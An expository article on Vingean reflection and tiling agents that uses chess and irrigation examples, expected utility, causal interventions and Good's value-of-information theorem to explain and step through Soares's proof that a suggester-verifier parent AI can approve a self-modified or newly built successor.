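# Vingean reflection for expected-utility maximizers in causal-graph world models

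## The problem of approving a successor whose choices cannot be predicted

Vingean reflection is reasoning about the outcomes of an agent's decisions, based on how it makes them, when the decisions themselves cannot be predicted. The problem arises whenever an agent (the parent) considers building a more capable one (the successor). The parent may also be rewriting its own code, in which case the modified version is the successor. In both cases, the parent must accept or reject the design before it can know what the successor will do. Most of the mathematical work on the problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in California, and people who used to work there.

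The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Deep Blue*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, credits it with the first superhuman chess. It had lost an earlier match to Kasparov by four games to two in February 1996. Three weeks later Horgan, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, asked its builders whether it always made the same move in a given position. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed its predecessor, said it might not, because many processors searched in parallel and the same program on the same hardware could behave differently on a second run. Murray Campbell, the team's best chess player, found it hard to explain even the moves it had already made, because each came out of a search of some 20 billion positions. Joseph Hoane, one of the programmers, admitted that any cheap commercial program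 could beat him easily.

Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its moves against Kasparov, but they had good reason to expect it to play to win, because they had written the procedure by which it searched possible continuations and picked a move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses this case in the LessWrong entry *Vingean reflection* and describes the programmers' belief as abstract but well justified. The belief was about the search's aim and did not guarantee success. The programmers were also right about the aim in 1996, when Deep Blue lost to Kasparov.

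### Vinge's principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes from chess to the claim that, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Programmers who set out to write a superhuman chess program therefore give up the ability to foresee its moves unaided. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it on the grounds that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story.

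The principle fails in small, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where a person can learn perfect play and no opponent can improve on it. A reader's comment below the Arbital entry also objects that a patient person could work out Deep Blue's exact move by carrying out its computations on paper. This is possible in principle, but working through 20 billion positions at one per second, without a break, would take more than 600 years. The principle therefore applies to reasoners with limited time and computing power.

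A reasoner who cannot predict an agent's moves may still be able to predict the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with a thought experiment. Someone playing against Deep Blue writes down, at each turn, a probability for every legal move. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The player's forecasts for the two machines are identical at each turn, yet the player expects to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something better than the move the player thought best, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would know where every sequence of moves leads and could forecast the result from the moves alone. For any other reasoner, knowing how a machine chooses its moves provides information that the move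 probabilities leave out. A parent has to rely on this information when it judges a successor.

### Speaking of the successor's actions in general terms

The obvious way for the parent to check a successor is backwards induction, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI. The parent goes through the situations that the successor may meet, computes what the successor would do in each, and judges the results. But a parent that could do this would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor "would not in any way be smarter". Building it might still bring some benefit, such as greater speed or a second body in another place, but not better judgement, since the parent could have taken all the same actions itself.

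Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general. Existing program verification methods could establish that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. A general running a whole war has far more freedom and will devise strategies nobody foresaw, so there is no comparable list of behaviours to check. Whoever appoints the general has to rely on an argument about how it makes decisions.

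Work on tiling turns this into a rule about the form of the parent's reasoning: what the successor perceives, thinks and does may appear only inside quantifiers. A quantifier is a phrase such as "for every" or "there is some". A parent breaks the rule if its argument runs, "On Tuesday the successor will sell the shares, and that will turn out well." It keeps the rule if it argues as follows:

> For every observation o′ and action a′, if the successor takes a′ on seeing o′, then a′ is at least as good, in expectation, as what it would have done by default.

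The parent may be able to establish the general statement by reading the successor's code. If the code executes an action only after it passes a certain test, then every action the successor takes will have passed that test, even if the parent cannot predict which ones.

An agent can reason the same way about its own future thoughts. In Yudkowsky's example, a chess player is deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot know in advance what it will think, or it would not need the minute, but it would not keep thinking if it expected those thoughts to be aimed at losing. Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable when it thinks the way it wants thinking to be done.

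### Utility, expectation and intervention

One action is "at least as good, in expectation" as another if its expected utility is at least as high. A utility function U assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 70 percent chance of utility 10 and a 30 percent chance of utility 0 has expected utility 7, so an agent that judges by expected utility prefers it to a guaranteed utility of 6. The usual defence of this standard is a theorem from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) restates in a form that a computer can check. If an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, such as preferring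 x to z whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, then some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the gambles exactly as the agent does.

Agents usually know something before they act. The conditional expectation E[U | O = o] is the average utility over only the cases in which the variable O has the value o. If O is the weather forecast, E[U | O = rain] is the average utility over the days with a forecast of rain.

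A causal graph shows which variables influence which others. Arrows join the variables and never lead from a variable back to itself. Each variable's value depends on chance and on the variables with arrows into it. The graph lets us distinguish two questions about an action A: what to expect on observing that A = a, and what to expect if something outside the graph sets A to a and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Setting the variable in this way is written do(A := a).

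An invented example with three variables shows how much the answers can differ. O is a chess position, strong or weak with equal probability. A is a player's choice to attack or defend. U is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Arrows run from O to A, because the player looks at the position before choosing, and from both O and A to U. The player attacks in 90 percent of strong positions and 10 percent of weak ones. The chances of winning are as follows.

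| | Strong position | Weak position |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Defend | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A spectator who sees an attack can infer that the position was strong with probability 0.9, since this player seldom attacks from a weak one. The spectator's calculation is

E[U | A = attack] = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

For games in which the player defends, the same calculation gives 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.43. Attacking looks much the better choice. Now suppose that a trainer orders the player to attack whatever the position. The order cuts the arrow from O to A, so an attack no longer carries any news about the position, which is strong half the time:

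E[U | do(A := attack)] = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

An order to defend gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. The trainer should order a defence, although the record of past games favours attack by a wide margin. People who study artificial agents from outside face much the same problem. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) works through six typical questions an analyst might ask about an agent, and finds that each needs an experiment because observation alone cannot answer it.

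Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, represents the agent as a node in a causal graph, with arrows coming in from what it observes and going out to what it affects. Its policy π maps each observation to an action. If a node it affects can become an agent with its own policy π′, the first agent can build a successor there.

The do-operation matters here for a slightly different reason than it did for the trainer. In the chess example, observing an attack and intervening to cause one give the same probability of winning once the position is known. In a strong position, that probability is 0.8, whoever decided on the attack. Soares's agent also sees its observation before it acts, but its policy is deterministic, so on seeing o it always takes the action π(o). For any other action a, E[U | O = o, A = a] is undefined, because it averages over cases that never happen. E[U | O =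 o, do(A := a)] is defined, because the intervention overrides the policy, so the agent can compare π(o) with actions it will not take.

### Formal theories and proofs

These tools define the parent's task precisely, but the parent still cannot carry it out. A textbook expected-utility maximizer computes the expected utility of every available action and takes the best one. To evaluate the action "build this successor", it would have to work out everything the successor would go on to do, which a less capable parent cannot do. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares hold in the abstract of their *Vingean Reflection* (reprinted in MIRI's *New report* of January 2015) that the expected-utility maximization framework fails to reflect Vinge's principle. They turn to agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors.

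A formal theory T consists of a precise language, a list of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof in T is a finite series of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. T proves a sentence φ, written T ⊢ φ, if some proof in T ends with φ. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a small program can check one. A proof shows that φ is true only if T is sound, meaning that T proves nothing false.

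Proofs suit the quantifier rule because a short proof can cover more cases than anyone could list. For example, n × (n + 1) is even for every whole number n, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. The parent wants a proof of this kind about every action its successor might take. Soares and Fallenstein add that engineers already use formal logic where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that an agent about to build something smarter than itself might well do the same. Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but in 2015 they defended the approach as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

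### What a tiling result has to deliver

An agent tiles if its decision rule approves successors that share its design. *Tiling agents theory*, on the Alignment Forum, compares this to identical tiles repeating across a plane. A successor that shares the design can still be an improvement, since it may have faster hardware, a better search or more information and decide by the same rule. The repetition matters because the successor will want to build successors too, and if its rule does not allow that, the improvement stops after one generation.

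Approval alone is easy to achieve, because a rule that approves every design tiles trivially. A rule that approves nothing is safe but useless. Many policies that a parent could install in a successor are unsafe, and only some of the safe ones are provably safe. Soares wants to find provably safe policies that resemble the parent's own.

The reasons for trusting the successor must also be available to the parent. An outside mathematician may be able to prove that the successor is trustworthy, but this does not help a parent that acts only on what it can establish in its own theory or by its own probabilities. The parent would naturally argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. In formal logic, the Löbian obstacle blocks this argument, because a consistent theory cannot prove that whatever it proves is true.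 *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the goal of the field as reasoning about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism". Inconsistency results when a parent trusts its own proofs too freely, and conservatism when it never trusts a successor's proofs.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the aim more broadly, as finding the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time. An agent with a harmful utility function may also tile perfectly, so a tiling theorem is not evidence that the goal it preserves is good.

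### Chronology

- 2013: Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Yudkowsky's post about it, of 6 June, is the earliest entry in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of writing on the subject.
- 2014: Fallenstein and Soares, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*; Soares, *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, which bears the date May and which MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced on 16 December.
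- 2015: Fallenstein and Soares, *Vingean Reflection* (January).
- 2018: two posts by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard* (June) and *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (August).
- 2025: Demski and colleagues, *Understanding Trust* (March); James Payor, *Working through a small tiling result* (May). An undated sequel to the March paper is *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*.
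- 2026: Nada Amin, *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*; *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October).

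## Why a shared world model and a shared utility make trust easy

A parent can most easily trust a successor that has the same utility function, reasons from the same world model, and always takes the best action by that standard. Trust then follows from a short calculation, and later constructions keep its outline but weaken its assumptions.

Suppose that the successor will observe some o′ and then choose an action a′. For each observation, it picks an action that maximizes

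E[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)],

where U is the parent's utility function and the expectation comes from the parent's world model. Let ρ stand for any other policy that the parent could install in the same place. Whatever ρ does on seeing o′, the successor could have done too, and it chose something at least as good. So for every o′,

E[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′(o′))] ≥ E[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := ρ(o′))].

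Multiplying both sides by the probability of o′ and summing over all observations preserves the inequality, because no probability is negative. The left side becomes the expected utility of running the successor, and the right side becomes that of running ρ. The parent now knows that the successor is at least as good as any alternative, without having identified any specific action. The expression π′(o′) appears only under "for every o′", as the quantifier rule requires. Soares averages over observations in the same way in his proof, with the successor's fallback policy in place of ρ.

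The addition works only if each observation has the same probability on both sides. If other people can read the successor's design and respond to it, installing π′ instead of ρ may change what the successor sees, in which case the two sums no longer match term by term.

A parent and successor that share a world model can still disagree at the moment of action, because the successor has updated the same probabilities on an observation that the parent has not made. It may therefore do something that the parent, knowing less, would have thought a mistake.

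### A field that may be dry or wet

Suppose the parent controls a field's irrigation and cannot see the soil, which is dry with probability 0.7 and wet with probability 0.3. Irrigating yields a utility of 10 if the soil is dry and 1 if it is wet. Not irrigating yields 2 if the soil is dry and 8 if it is wet. The parent could build a successor with a soil sensor. Each entry in the table is a utility multiplied by the probability of the soil state.

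| | Dry soil | Wet soil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigate | 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 7.3 |
| Leave the water off | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Better of the two | 7.0 | 2.4 | 9.4 |

Always irrigating is worth 7.3 and never irrigating is worth 3.8. A maximizing successor that sees the soil chooses the action with the larger entry in each column, so it is worth 9.4. The gain of 2.1 over the best fixed policy comes entirely from wet soil, where the successor gets 8 and a parent that always irrigates gets 1. A sensor that cost more than 2.1 would not be worth having.

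On wet soil the successor leaves the water off, although the parent would have turned it on. A parent that learns only that the water is off should infer that the soil is wet, not that the successor has made a mistake, just as an observer should not assume that a surprising move by Deep Blue is a blunder.

The result depends on the parent and successor sharing both a world model and a utility. A successor that cared only about saving water would never irrigate, and the parent's expected utility would be 3.8. A successor that shared the parent's utility but took the sensor's "dry" signal to mean wet would irrigate only wet soil. The parent's expected utility would then be 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, which is lower than for always irrigating or never irrigating.

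### Good's theorem on free information

The field is a small instance of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out its proof and history. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. He was challenging the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. Suppose someone betting on a horse knows that the champion jockey will ride it, and also knows many other relevant facts. On the view Ayer challenged, the probability given the jockey alone and the probability given all the facts are equally correct, so it is hard to explain why the bettor should use the second. Good's answer was that a bettor who can use more evidence at no cost expects to do at least as well by using it.

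In Good's set-up an agent chooses among acts A_j, and u_ij is the utility of act A_j if hypothesis H_i is true. The agent can act at once, or it can first make a free observation with possible outcomes E_k, update its probabilities and then act. For each act and outcome, let

f(j, k) = Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij.

This is the amount that act A_j contributes to expected utility through the cases in which the observation turns out as E_k. The entries in the first two rows of the table above are values of f. Good's theorem is then

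Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k).

On the left the agent picks the best act separately for each outcome, and on the right it commits to one act for all of them. Picking separately cannot be worse, because the agent can still pick the same act every time. The two sides are equal only if one act is best for every outcome with positive probability.

The value of information shrinks as the sensor becomes less reliable, but it does not fall below zero. If the sensor is right 90 percent of the time in either kind of soil, irrigating on a "dry" reading contributes 6.33 and leaving the water off on a "wet" reading contributes 2.30, for a total of 8.63. If it is right only 70 percent of the time, a "wet" reading is too weak to change the decision, because irrigating after that reading contributes 2.31 and leaving the water off contributes 2.10. The successor therefore irrigates whatever the reading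 and is worth 7.3, the same as a machine with no sensor.

Torsell traces results of this kind from before Good to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage. Hosiasson gave two arguments about a person who makes a long series of bets. The first assumes that the bettor's probabilities equal the actual frequencies of the events, and shows that she actually gains at least as much with more evidence. The second drops that assumption and shows only that she expects to gain at least as much, by her own probabilities. A parent's reason for trusting its successor is of this weaker kind, since every expectation in the argument comes from the parent's own world model.

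Good also assumed that the agent would choose well after making the observation. This is natural in his setting, because the later chooser is the same person with the same aims. When the later chooser is a newly built machine, Good's arithmetic is unchanged, but the parent has the difficult task of showing that its successor will choose well.

### What the parent could have worked out for itself

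A parent that can calculate the 9.4 must already know which action is best on dry soil and which is best on wet soil, so it knows the successor's whole policy. It could wire the sensor to the tap, to open on "dry" and close on "wet", and would not need a successor that thinks. This is backwards induction again, since the parent can predict everything except what the sensor will show.

The parent can make the averaging argument without doing these calculations. Suppose the field has 20 sensors, each reading either "dry" or "wet". There are 1,048,576 possible observations and, with two actions for each, more than two million conditional expectations. A parent that knows the successor will compute them all correctly can conclude, without computing any itself, that no other policy would do better.

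But this conclusion only ranks policies for the field, and a maximizing parent may have other options. Suppose a neighbour offers to rent the field for a guaranteed utility of 8. The parent knows from the averaging argument that the successor is worth at least 7.3, the value of always irrigating, but not whether it is worth more than 8. To find out, the parent must compute the figure of 9.4, or something close to it, which means doing much of the successor's thinking. So a parent that uses exact expectations generally cannot both leave the successor's choices unpredicted and be sure of taking the best action overall.

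The premise is also hard to meet, because no real machine can maximize expected utility exactly outside small examples. If the successor works with estimates, it may choose actions other than those the parent's expectations favour, and the inequality can fail for some observations.

### Maximizers, satisficers and meliorizers

Arbital's *Other-izing* compares maximizing with two less demanding rules. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. A meliorizer replaces its current policy, the fallback, only with one that has higher expected utility. In the proof-based work, it can also accept an option that equals the fallback. The field has four possible policies: follow the sensor (9.4), always irrigate (7.3), never irrigate (3.8) and do the opposite of what the sensor suggests (1.7).

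| | Accepts a policy if | Has to work out | Accepts for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | no available policy is worth more | how it compares with every other policy | follow the sensor |
| Satisficer, threshold 7 | it is worth at least 7 | whether this one policy reaches 7 | follow the sensor; always irrigate |
| Meliorizer, fallback "never irrigate" | it is worth at least as much as the fallback | how it compares with one other policy | follow the sensor; always irrigate; never irrigate |

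According to Arbital, maximizing is unrealistic for an agent with limited computing power. Satisficing takes much less computation but can sacrifice a good deal of utility. In Arbital's example, the threshold is 0.95 and the agent has found a policy X worth 0.98. The agent may still settle for following X most of the time, with a small chance of following a policy Y worth nothing. A 3 percent chance of Y still meets the threshold, since 0.97 × 0.98 is a little over 0.95. A meliorizer can also miss better policies. If its fallback is never to irrigate, it may discover that always irrigating is better, switch to that, and never consider the sensor.

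The rules also differ in the successors they allow. Satisficers can approve similar satisficers, but a satisficer will also approve a maximizing version of itself if it expects that version to reach the threshold. *Agents that don't become maximisers* explains why maximizers don't approve satisficers in the same way. A maximizer chooses policy p over policy q when p has higher expected utility. Since p then reaches any threshold that q reaches, a satisficer may make the same choice. The satisficer may also choose q if q reaches the threshold, but the maximizer's rule forbids this. Someone who builds a satisficer because its behaviour seems milder therefore can't count on its successors being satisficers. Arbital describes a similar weakness in meliorizers, which can approve other meliorizers even though becoming a maximizer, or some other kind of agent, might have higher expected utility.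 It lists finding a better rule than these three as an open problem.

### From goals to expected utility

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, deals mainly with agents that have a goal instead of a utility function. Such an agent takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve the goal or make no difference. A goal is either achieved or not, so the agent has nothing to average, and the main difficulty is the Löbian obstacle, which the paper shows technical ways to avoid. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), also reports an extension to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, and a "very crude" extension to probabilistic environments and expected utility.

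Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also said that they lacked "a fundamental decision criterion for self-modifying probabilistic agents", and they regarded choosing one as an open problem. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent can seldom prove that an action will succeed, because almost any action might fail. It can usually prove only statements about probabilities or expected utilities, so it needs a rule for deciding which of these statements justify an action.

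In May 2014, participants in a MIRI workshop studied expected-utility maximizers that make a series of choices and replace themselves with a successor at every step. They wanted to know when such an agent would "tile", or choose another maximizer as its successor. Yudkowsky summarized the results in *Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers*. According to the abstract, which MIRI published in June, the group analysed one candidate condition and found that maximizing at each stage was not actually optimal because of the Optimizer's Curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that the agent has overestimated. They then constructed a function, η, that should allow maximizers to tile, and called it "extremely artificial". They were still looking for the necessary and sufficient condition.

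Demski and colleagues returned to expected-utility maximizers in 2025. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though Armstrong had no positive tiling result.

### Why a fallback suits agents that rely on proofs

In the same month as the workshop, Soares used the more modest standard of beating a fallback. This suits proof-based agents because they need to prove only one inequality about one option. To prove that an option is the best, an agent would have to compare it with everything else it might do, including actions whose consequences it cannot work out. A satisficer also needs only one inequality, but somebody has to choose its threshold, and if the threshold is too high, no option qualifies and the rule gives the agent nothing to do. A meliorizer, which uses the fallback standard, carries on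 with its fallback if it fails to prove anything.

The averaging argument still works with this weaker standard. Suppose, for every observation, the successor either follows its fallback or takes an action it has proved to be at least as good. If its proofs are correct, the successor does at least as well on average as its fallback. If that fallback is at least as good as the parent's fallback, the parent can approve the successor.

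This standard also eases the trouble with exact expectations. Suppose the parent and successor both have the fallback of always irrigating, and the successor has an accurate sensor. When the soil is wet, the successor searches for a proof that leaving the water off is at least as good as irrigating. If it finds one, it leaves the water off and gets 8. Otherwise it irrigates and gets 1. On dry soil it irrigates in either case. The design's expected utility is therefore 9.4 if the search succeeds and 7.3 if it fails. A parent that cannot carry out the search itself does not know which figure is correct, and could not predict what the successor would do even if it knew the soil was wet. It can still approve the design, because both figures are at least 7.3, the expected utility of the fallback.

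The parent's approval does depend on the successor proving only true statements. If the successor wrongly "proved" that dry soil needs no water, it would get 2 where the fallback gets 10, so the parent needs a reason, within its own theory, to rule out such errors.

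## A tiling theorem for an agent that is a node in a causal graph

Soares showed that if a parent can prove four things about a successor, it can prove that building the successor is at least as good as the parent's fallback. His theorem formalizes the averaging argument and isolates the step where the parent relies on the successor's proofs. In the simpler of its two versions, the attempt to build the successor is certain to succeed.

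The parent is a node A in the causal graph, and the successor is a node A′ that A affects. Each has one observation node, O for the parent and O′ for the successor, whose value can include everything the agent sees. There are finitely many possible observations and available actions. Some of the parent's actions program A′ with a policy π′. Soares uses A′ sometimes for the policy and sometimes for the action it outputs. The formulas make sense if A′ is the action.

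Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, had already proved a similar result without a graph. They counted the agent's internal state after a choice as part of the action, so rewriting its own code and leaving it unchanged were both actions the agent could take. The graph version also covers both cases, since A′ may be a separate machine or the parent itself a moment later.

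### The suggester-verifier algorithm

The parent and its successor are both suggester-verifier agents. Each has a suggester, which is a program that looks for good actions, and a verifier, which is a much simpler program that checks proofs. The suggester can be as complicated as its builders like, because nobody has to trust it. To specify such an agent, its builders choose a theory T, a utility function U, a suggester σ and a fallback policy π_fb.

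1. It receives an observation o.
2. It runs the suggester on o. The suggester returns either an error or a pair (a, p), in which a is an action and p is supposed to be a proof.
3. The verifier checks whether p is a valid proof, in T, of the target theorem for o and a.
4. If p is valid, the agent executes a. If p is invalid, or the suggester returned an error, the agent executes π_fb(o).

*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) gives this as three lines of pseudocode. Its suggester also receives as input the default action, which it has to match.

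The target theorem is

E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].  (1)

The left side is the expected utility of taking the proposed action after seeing o, and the right side is that of taking the fallback action. Soares writes that the proposed action must exceed the fallback, but the formula also allows a tie. The letters o and a stand for particular values written into the sentence, so the agent can't use a proof for one observation to justify taking the same action after another.

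The agent never has to calculate either side of the inequality, because a proof can show that one side is at least as large as the other without giving a value for either. Fallenstein and Soares require the suggester and the fallback policy to be programs that the agent can run, but expected utility only has to be defined in the language of the agent's theory.

If T proves nothing false, a faulty suggester can make the agent miss opportunities but cannot make it do worse, in expectation, than its fallback. Fallenstein and Soares connect this with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's hope for a machine that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The verifier, together with a fallback such as doing nothing, makes the agent almost certainly not destructive. Whether it is probably beneficial depends on the suggester, which the builders choose in the hope that it will find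 something better than the fallback.

The agent must also be able to reason about its fallback. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the source of the name "target theorem", is a design for a program that rewrites itself when it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares describe it as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain one. Such a machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a machine that carried on with one might accept any action, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its fallback. An agent whose fallback is to do nothing avoids this difficulty because it knows exactly what its fallback involves.

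### Four conditions on the successor

Suppose that the parent has seen o and is considering an action a that programs A′ with the policy π′. Most of its reasoning now takes place on the assumption that O = o and under the intervention do(A := a), so Soares abbreviates

E_oa[ · | · ] = E[ · | O = o, do(A := a), · ]

and defines P_oa for probabilities in the same way. These are the parent's own expectations and probabilities, given what it has seen and supposing that it takes a.

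In the example of the field with dry or wet soil, the parent's fallback is now to build nothing and never irrigate, which is worth 3.8. The action a installs a controller with a free and accurate soil sensor, and the controller's fallback is to always irrigate. The parent's observation o gives no information about the soil.

Condition (2) concerns the successor's code. For some fallback policy π′_fb and some theory T′, the parent's theory must prove how the successor picks its actions:

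T ⊢ for all o′ and a′, if π′(o′) = a′, then either a′ = π′_fb(o′) or □_T′⌜E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)] ≥ E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′_fb(o′))]⌝.  (2)

□_T′⌜φ⌝ means that φ has a proof in T′. The successor therefore always either follows its fallback or takes an action that can be proved in T′ to be at least as good. If the successor is a suggester-verifier agent, the parent can establish this by reading its program. The program need not be the same as the parent's, and any other design that meets this condition also qualifies. In the field, the controller either turns the water on or has a proof that leaving it off is at least as good, given the reading.

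Condition (3) compares the two fallbacks:

T ⊢ E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].  (3)

On the left side of the inequality, the parent builds the successor, and an intervention then makes A′ follow the successor's fallback regardless of the observation. On the right side, the parent follows its own fallback, and the successor may never exist. In the field example, the inequality is 7.3 ≥ 3.8. Here the parent has to compare two definite courses of action, which it can do because fallbacks are simple policies.

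Condition (4) is the reflection schema for the successor's theory. For every formula φ(n) with one free variable,

T ⊢ for all n, □_T′⌜φ(n)⌝ → φ(n).  (4)

Whatever T′ proves about a number n is true of n, and T proves this. In the field example, this condition excludes a controller that "proves" that dry soil needs no water. It is the hardest condition to meet because, by the Löbian obstacle, no consistent theory can be both T and T′.

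Condition (5) concerns the act of building:

T ⊢ P_oa[A′ = π′(O′)] = 1.  (5)

If the parent takes a, A′ is certain to behave as π′ prescribes. Soares writes the formula without "T ⊢", but his argument needs the parent to be able to prove it. This condition rules out a failed installation, a jammed valve and anyone else reprogramming the controller.

### The proof

From these four conditions T can derive the target theorem. The line numbers are Soares's. The proof begins by rewriting the value of building the successor as the value of an intervention on A′:

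T ⊢ E_oa[U] = E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))].  (6)

Soares justifies this by condition (5). It also depends on a rule that he leaves implicit: setting a variable to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) lists this rule, the composition axiom, among the properties that hold in all causal models. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) credits it to a 1998 paper by Galles and Pearl and gives it as a formula:

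W_x(u) = w implies Y_{x,w}(u) = Y_x(u).

Here u is one possible outcome of all the chance factors in the graph. W_x(u) is the value of W when an intervention sets X to x, and Y_{x,w}(u) is the value of Y when interventions set X to x and W to w. If setting X to x already makes W equal w, also setting W to w has no effect on Y. For line (6), X is the parent's action, W is A′ and Y is U. By condition (5), the action a already makes A′ equal π′(O′), except in cases with total probability zero. Setting A′ to that value therefore leaves U unchanged outside those cases, so the average of U stays the same.

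The earlier chess example shows why this is compatible with the difference between observing and intervening. Ordering the player to attack in every position changes the chance of winning. With no orders, the player wins 79 percent of games from strong positions and 38 percent from weak ones, or 58.5 percent overall. If the trainer instead ordered the player, in each game, to do what the player was about to do anyway, the player would still win 58.5 percent of games.

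The next step splits the right side of (6) by observation:

E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))] = Σ_o′ P_oa[O′ = o′] × E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′(o′))].

This step also has an unstated premise, that O′ is not downstream of A′. If the sensor measured the soil after the controller had watered it, the probability of a "wet" reading would depend on the controller's choice, and P_oa[O′ = o′] would be the wrong weight. Judea Pearl discusses the same premise in *Identifying conditional plans* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2006). A reader pointed out that the formula in Pearl's textbook for an action chosen after a measurement assumes that the action does not change the measurement. Pearl replied that the observations that dictate an action are never changed by that action, though earlier actions may change them. The premise holds automatically in Soares's graph because an arrow already runs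 from O′ to A′, and a path from A′ back to O′ would complete a cycle.

Lines (7) and (8) bring in the successor's proofs. Let φ(o′, a′) be the inequality that the successor has to prove:

φ(o′, a′) is E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)] ≥ E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′_fb(o′))].  (7)

The reflection schema covers formulas with one variable and φ has two, but the observations and actions are finite in number, so each pair (o′, a′) can have its own number n. Condition (4) then gives

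T ⊢ for all o′ and a′, □_T′⌜φ(o′, a′)⌝ → φ(o′, a′).  (8)

Soares asks for the schema for every formula, but φ is the only one for which he uses it.

Condition (2) leaves two possibilities for each o′. If the successor follows its fallback, the two sides of φ are the same quantity and the inequality holds trivially. If the successor takes some other action, T′ proves φ for that action, and by (8) φ is true. In both cases,

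T ⊢ for all o′, E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′(o′))] ≥ E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′_fb(o′))].  (9)

In the accompanying prose, Soares writes that, for each o′, T either proves that the successor follows its fallback or proves that T′ proves the inequality. Condition (2) gives only that T proves one or the other holds, without proving which, and the proof needs no more than that. To find out which holds, the parent might have to run the successor on o′, and it would then be predicting the successor's choices after all.

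Multiplying both sides of (9) by the probability of o′ and adding up gives

T ⊢ Σ_o′ P_oa[O′ = o′] × E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′(o′))] ≥ Σ_o′ P_oa[O′ = o′] × E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′_fb(o′))].  (10)

The weights are the same on both sides because both suppose that the parent has seen o and taken a, and A′ cannot affect O′. Reversing the earlier split turns each sum back into a single expectation:

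T ⊢ E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))] ≥ E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))].  (11)

By condition (3), the right side of (11) is at least the value of the parent's fallback, so

T ⊢ E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].  (12)

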